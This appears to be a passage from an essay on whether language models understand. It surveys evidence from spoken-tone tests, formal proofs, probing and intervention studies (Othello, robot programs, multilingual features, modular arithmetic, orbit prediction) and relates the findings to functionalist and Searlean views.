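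*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people reason about everyday causes by matching patterns, because such problems are usually too open-ended for an abstract model of the situation to help much. The best language models did better than people on its tests. If people understand the things they reason about in this way, a sceptic can't show that a machine lacks understanding just by showing that it matches patterns.

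### Tone of voice

A transcript leaves out much of what a speaker conveys. "You've finished the salt" can be a statement, a question or an accusation, depending on how somebody says it. Some systems turn speech into text before passing it to a language model, so the model doesn't receive the speaker's tone. Other systems process the sound itself, but they might still rely only on the words.

To test whether a system uses tone of voice as well as words, a researcher can record one sentence in several tones, or make the words and the voice disagree. If an actor says "What a wonderful surprise" in a furious voice and the system reports that she is pleased, it is relying on the words. If it gives the same answer whatever the tone, it could have got that answer from a transcript. People should take the test too, since the actor may not sound as angry as she intends. Emphasis needs separate questions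 because it can change what a sentence implies. "*Anna* didn't take the salt" suggests that somebody else did, while "Anna didn't take the *salt*" suggests that she took something else.

A Turing test for speech measures whether a machine sounds human. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judged whether the voices in spoken dialogues were human. They accepted real speakers 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. They accepted GPT-4o 26% and 23% of the time, and no system reached 40% in either language. Machines that pass for human in writing are evidently much easier to recognize when they talk. But these results don't show how well machines understand tone, since a person with a flat voice may still notice sarcasm in others.

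Hearing tone isn't the same as understanding words. The companion who knew no Estonian heard that the stranger was angry but didn't understand what he said. A speech model that used only the transcript would understand "Kao minema!", if it understood anything, but miss the anger. That would be a real gap in its understanding of the speaker, but a person who reads the same words in a letter has the same gap.

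### Proving something new

Mathematics offers a better way to exclude memorised answers. AI systems have now proved theorems that no mathematician had proved before, so they can't have memorised the proofs from earlier publications. They have written some of these proofs in languages such as Lean, which let a computer check every step. A charming style can sway a judge in the imitation game, but it has no effect on a proof checker.

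Blind luck does not seriously explain finding a long proof either. If a proof takes 100 steps and there are only ten options at each step, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible sequences, so a system has to be good at choosing the promising ones. It may still have made thousands of attempts, with the checker rejecting the bad ones. One success after many failures shows that the system can find a proof, but not that it would solve the next problem on its first attempt. The system may also have taken most of the ideas from earlier papers, as mathematicians do.

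The proof checker Lean checks only the form of a proof, so a proof that passes leaves open what the system that wrote it meant by its words. In projective geometry, any two points lie on exactly one line, and any two lines in a plane meet in exactly one point. If we swap "point" and "line" throughout a proof about the projective plane, the proof is still correct. It therefore can't show whether a system that wrote "point" meant a point or a line, or whether it meant anything.

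Many mathematicians would reply that a point in this kind of geometry is just whatever stands in the right relations to lines. If so, a system that finds new proofs about points has shown that it understands most of what there is to understand about them. The same reasoning gives much less support to the claim that it understands "salt". Even in mathematics, the evidence would be stronger if the system could also explain the main idea to a student, find the flaw in a proof that almost works, and say which assumption the theorem doesn't need. A person who understands a proof can usually do these things. Lean can identify the step where a formal proof fails, but it can't explain the main idea.

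### How to read a failure

Researchers who want to rule out memorized answers have to keep writing new questions, because published ones soon turn up in training data, and even a new question may resemble an old one. Lin points out that models sometimes reproduce their training text word for word, but that not everything they write is copied. There are many cases between copying and working something out from nothing, and most of people's answers fall there too.

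The wording of a question can also change the result. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas gave OpenAI's o3 a nonsense version of a post asking whether a kind of Dutch bacon the writer had bought was safe to eat raw. The model produced a story about somebody worried about MSG, a flavour enhancer. When they changed one nonsense word back to "Netherlands", it produced a story about Dutch smoked beef and got nearly everything else right. Anyone who had tried only the first version would have thought much less of the model. It helps to use several wordings, as Zimmerman and colleagues did, and to report how much the results vary.

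Inferring from a failure that an ability is missing is especially risky. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) mentions critics who asked a model to draw a tree diagram, in the style of one school of linguistics, for "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John". They took its failure as a sign that it lacked basic principles of linguistic structure. But hardly any English speakers could draw that diagram, and most would need a moment to notice that the sentence is incomplete, with three subjects and only two verbs.

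The opposite mistake is to excuse every failure. If a model can't say where the spoon ended up after three moves, and does no better with other wordings or time to reason, the simplest explanation is that it didn't follow the story. The failure is stronger evidence of this when the same model succeeds on a version that makes all the same demands except the one in question, just as good repetition in a patient with aphasia rules out deafness as the cause.

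Sometimes a model has information that its answers don't reveal. Lupyan notes that base models seem unable to answer questions about whether a sentence is grammatical. Yet the probabilities they assign to words do distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

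## What can be learned from looking inside a model?

Two systems can give the same answer for different reasons, like Ryle's two boys, one of whom calculates while the other answers by rote. Researchers may be able to tell such systems apart by asking more questions, but with a language model they can also examine the calculation itself. They can record every number the model computes, change some of them and run the calculation again, though it is hard to find out what the numbers do.

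A model processes text in a series of stages called layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, the *activations*, for every token. To find out whether the activations contain a piece of information, researchers train a *probe*, a small separate program that predicts the information from the activations alone. For example, to test for information about whether a door in a story is open, they record the model's activations for thousands of stories, label each story "open" or "shut", train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. A positive total means "open". If the activations are 2 and −1, the weights 3 and 4, and the constant −1, the total is 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, so the probe predicts "open".

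An accurate probe can mislead in two ways. The model may never use the information the probe finds. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) warns that a feature that is easy to read from the activations may have no effect on the output. The probe may also have computed the answer itself from other information in the activations, rather than reading an answer the model had already computed.

To check whether the model uses the information, researchers carry out an *intervention*. They change the activations until the probe's output indicates that the door is shut, then let the model continue. If the next character now has to knock, the model was probably using the information the probe detected.

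### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known early example of this method is a network trained on Othello, a game played with black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows where the discs are but not their current colours, because each disc may have changed colour several times.

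Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They gave it each move as one of 60 tokens, without any information that the tokens stood for squares on a board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They then removed a quarter of all possible games by training a network only on games that didn't open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it could not have been relying on memorised games.

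Li and colleagues next trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong. A more complex probe, itself a small neural network, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, or about one square per board. The same kind of probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong when it read an untrained network. The probe therefore couldn't have achieved the lower error rate just by computing the board from whatever information about the moves an untrained network preserves.

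For the intervention, the researchers adjusted the activations until the probe indicated a change to one square. They repeated the adjustment in later layers, which would otherwise have used information about the old board. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 positions from possible games, the intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In 1,000 other positions, which no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially convincing because those positions can't have appeared in the network's training data.

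*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why the linear probes failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so a linear probe can't find a single pattern for "black". Linear probes worked when researchers trained them to look for "mine", "yours" and "empty", and the researchers could change the network's moves with simple additions to its activations. This strengthens the earlier result, because a linear probe can do very little computation itself.

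*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes the interventions to confirm that the record of the board has a causal role in the network's predictions, which seems right. But somebody who had seen only the 60 tokens could keep the same record on squared paper without knowing that it described a game. The experiment shows that the network keeps track of something with the structure of an Othello board, but it doesn't show that the network knows what a disc is.

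### When the probe might supply the meaning

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a test for the other problem, that the probe may work out the information itself rather than read it from the model. They used a programming language in which five commands make a robot move, turn left or right, and pick up or put down markers on a grid. They trained a model on 500,000 programs, each preceded by five pairs of grids showing the robot's world before and after the program ran. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs it wrote for new pairs of grids were correct.

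The training text never showed what happened partway through a program. Even so, probes could read from the model's activations, with some success, the robot's position and direction after each command, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. But perhaps the model stored only a list of the commands so far, and the probe had learned what the commands meant.

Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant. One version swapped left and right. Another reassigned all five commands, so that "turnRight" made the robot move forward and "move" made it turn left. They worked out where the robot would have gone under the new meanings, and trained new probes to find those results in the *original* activations. If the activations contained only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones.

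The table gives each probe's combined score for position, direction and obstacles, as a percentage.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The scores always fell, so the activations seem to contain something about the original meanings. But the size of the drop is hard to interpret, because under the reassigned meanings the commands for markers also turn the robot, so its path may simply be harder to work out. Swapping left and right is fairer in this respect, because the new path is usually a mirror image of the old one. But a probe could often get the new path by reflecting the old one, so this version probably underestimates how much the model contributes.

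The most powerful probe also lost the least accuracy, which suggests that it could work out more of what the commands do by itself. Jin and Rinard's control is good evidence that the model represents some of what the commands do, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information, because they changed the meanings of the commands rather than the network's activations, as Li and colleagues did.

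### The same features in several languages

Researchers can't list every fact about the world that a large language model might represent the way they can list the squares of a board, so they often train a second network to break the model's activations down into *features*, recurring patterns that each tend to appear with one kind of input. A single number in the model may be part of many features, but usually only a few features are strongly active at once. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

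Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active in all three languages. These features triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then put into the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

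The researchers also replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" found using an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot". They could change the language of the answer separately. But to produce synonyms, they had to make the new features about six times as strong as normal, so this experiment is better evidence of what those features can do than of how much the model ordinarily relies on them.

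The Estonian speaker who understands "Kao minema!" can say the same thing in another language she knows, and features shared across languages would help explain how a model does this. These features connect the English word "small" with its French and Chinese equivalents, as a very good dictionary does, but they don't by themselves connect the word with small things.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found the same shared structure in models trained without any English, which suggests that it does not depend on English serving as a hidden common language. In their models, later layers turned the shared features into output in particular languages. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) extends this to grammar, reporting that four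 models reuse shared mechanisms for each grammatical phenomenon across fifteen languages instead of having separate ones for each language. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* examines models that unexpectedly switch languages in the middle of an answer, and identifies one process that keeps the answer in one language and another that represents meaning.

A feature that appears in many languages may still do different things in each. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether a feature that seems to start a translation still does so when the languages of the instruction, the source text and the translation change. Shared features also don't guarantee that a model can use its knowledge equally well in every language. Sun, Huang and colleagues report in *Bridging the Language Gap* that models can answer a question in English that requires several facts, then fail the same question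 in another language. A bilingual person who had worked out the answer in English could normally give it in her other language too.

### Three levels of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use results of this kind to argue that models have some forms of understanding. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts or aspects are connected, and they distinguish three levels of understanding.

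*Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways one thing can appear. The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active for the bridge's name, for descriptions of it in several languages and for pictures of it, but responded only weakly to similar bridges. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

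This shows that the feature affects what the model says about the bridge. But a person's concept of a bridge also lets her make inferences, such as that she could get across the water. Beckmann and Queloz agree that such connections between concepts are important, and describe how later steps in the model's calculation can activate related features. For example, "cat" may activate "mammal" and "furriness".

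*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts in ways that depend on how things happen to be. For example, Marie Curie was a physicist, but nothing in the concept of Marie Curie requires this. In an experiment described by Anthropic, Claude combined two such facts to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, activating features for Texas and then for Austin. When researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. If the model had merely memorised "Austin" as the answer to the question, the replacement should not have changed the answer in this way. Beckmann and Queloz use the Othello network as their example of a model that also keeps track of a changing situation.

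*Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a rule that covers them all. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate it with a small network trained to add two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. At first the network memorised the sums it had seen and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. This happened only when training also penalised large weights, which made it harder for the network to keep all the memorised answers.

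The network had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle with 113 steps. Adding 55 and 71 means going 55 steps round and then another 71, which ends at step 13. The network calculated the position with the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. It then gave each possible answer *c* a score based on

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

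Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to be added, and *k* is how many times the full set of 113 numbers goes round the circle. The score is 1 when *c* is the right answer. With only one circle, the answers next to it score almost as well, so the network used five circles with different values of *k*. Two are enough to show why this helps. For 55 + 71, circles with *k* = 1 and *k* = 20 would give these scores:

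| Possible answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

The first circle hardly distinguishes 13 from 14, and the second hardly distinguishes 13 from 30, but together they clearly favour 13. Researchers confirmed that the network used this method by measuring how well it did with the parts that carried out the method switched off, and then with only those parts left on. They also found that the general method formed while the network still had its memorised answers, which training then gradually removed.

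This is strong evidence that a network trained only on examples can learn a general method. But the network could do only this one kind of sum, and nothing connected its 113 number tokens with quantities. Like Levesque's man with the pamphlet, it could add without knowing that the marks stood for numbers. The top level of the hierarchy is about how general a method is, so a system can reach it in one narrow task while understanding very little else.

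Beckmann and Queloz also doubted that models were good at finding new rules on the spot, because models struggled with the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out a rule from a few examples. Later models have scored far higher on these puzzles, so that evidence is now out of date, but the scores don't show how the models found the rules.

### Arithmetic from partial rules

Large language models often combine many partial methods instead of using one general rule. Anthropic found that Claude added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other worked out that its last digit was 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum. An estimate of 89 would have been closer to 85, so a method like this is reliable only if the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum.

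When researchers asked Claude how it had solved an addition problem, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It probably learned this explanation from people's writing, separately from learning to add. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence of how it reached an answer.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) calls a collection of partial rules a "bag of heuristics". One of the units it describes favours answers such as 5, 05 and 005. No single unit can add, but each makes some answers more likely, and together they may give the correct answer the most support.

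A model that uses partial rules may still be able to add, since the school method also relies on a memorised table of small sums. If the parts together give the right answer for numbers that were not in its training data, Levesque's reasoning gives us grounds to call the process addition, however untidy it is. A model whose rules fail whenever the numbers are longer or less familiar than those in training has learned something narrower than addition.

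Beckmann and Queloz think that a "motley mix" of good and bad methods is typical of language models. Even the Othello network seems to use some local rules, such as one that updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Near the end of the game, it also seems to rely less on its record of the board.

Researchers studying how a model handles logical arguments found a mechanism that correctly followed an argument's form, but mechanisms that responded to its content often overrode it. The model was less likely to accept an argument from "All apples are vegetations" and "All vegetations are institutions" to "Some apples are institutions" than one of the same general kind about fruit. People make similar mistakes, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can also notice a shortcut and correct it with a more general principle. In their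 view, a model's success on many questions can't show which of its methods produced the answers, so it doesn't justify the same trust as a person's success.

Other researchers have partly separated these methods by removing weights that mattered only for a few inputs. The model then got worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically. So the same model may use both memorised text, as critics say, and general methods, as defenders say.

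### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model may also predict very accurately without finding the principle that explains its predictions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

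Researchers tested whether the network had learned the physics behind the orbits by training it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup>, where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers gave the network only 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

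Vafa and colleagues then gave it force data from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which leaves out the distance and the other mass. The program found the right law every time when it was given predictions from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

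The strange formulas shouldn't be taken as laws that the network was following, because the program had to return some formula even for bad predictions that didn't follow any simple one. The network may also have lacked information it needed. The planets in the simulation were so light compared with their suns that their masses hardly affected their orbits, so the forces, which depend on those masses, couldn't be worked out from the orbits. To address this, Vafa and colleagues trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. They showed it two of the correct answers for each pair before asking for the rest, but the best formula was still wrong.

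Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on networks that had learned Othello. They labelled each board position 0 or 1 at random, trained a network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the network that had already learned to predict moves scored 0.70, and so did one with no such training. On a second measure, of whether the networks distinguished different boards, the first scored 0.62 and the second 0.84. In another experiment, a model trained further to reconstruct the board often got squares wrong, but its mistaken board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. They conclude that the model had recovered "enough of" the board to find the legal moves.

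This is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, because a network can use a record of the board to choose moves and still fail to draw on it when learning a new task. But understanding a situation usually helps a person with new tasks. A player who knows where the discs are can say at once whether Black has more, even if nobody has asked her before.

A model could lack Newton's law and still understand something about orbits, as Johannes Kepler did when he described the planets' paths very accurately before Newton was born. The networks were also small and trained only on positions, and another kind might do better. Vafa and colleagues mention a network that did recover the law of gravity after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the ordinary network failed. Learning to predict can lead a model to a principle, since the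 small network that learned to add on a circle did find one, but the failure on orbits shows that accurate prediction alone is weak evidence that a model has done so.

### Which philosophical positions do the findings support?

The results are strong evidence against the view that language models only continue familiar strings of words. The Othello network tracked the state of a board it had never seen, and Claude's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento when researchers changed an intermediate step. Anyone who thinks a model must work like Block's table has to explain why such changes have the effects researchers predict.

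Looking inside a model is most useful to functionalists, who think understanding depends on states with the right causal role, because interventions can test whether a state has the role they claim for it. The findings don't show how much of that role is enough. The partial rules and the false laws of gravity suggest that a model may have the right organisation for one task and lack it for a closely related one, so asking whether a model understands "opposite" or "force" is more informative than asking whether it understands language as a whole.

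The findings also help people who think a state gets its content from the information it carries and from how training selected it. A probe can show that a state carries information, and an intervention can show that the model uses it. But researchers still have to show that training selected the state because it carries that information, and the information may be about patterns in text rather than the world. For people who think understanding is an ability, looking inside a model is useful mainly for predicting where the ability will fail. If understanding is an experience, none of these experiments shows whether a model has it.

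A follower of Searle can accept every result. Suppose the man in the room runs the Othello network by hand. A researcher passes him a note telling him to change some of the numbers on his worksheet, and as a result he hands out a different token. He has carried out the intervention without learning that the tokens are moves in a game. Searle's follower would say that the network doesn't understand this either, and that the numbers represent discs only to the researchers who built the probe and named its outputs.

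The researchers chose the features' names, but not which inputs activate a feature or what happens when they change it. A follower of Searle can grant this and still say that these are the wrong kind of causes, just as Searle said that a perfect simulation of a Chinese speaker's neurons would not understand Chinese. But then no discovery about how a model organises its calculations could count against his view, even if the model worked exactly as a brain does. He has to defend that view with the argument about the room and the claim that brains have causal powers a program alone can't provide, and looking inside the model can't settle either.
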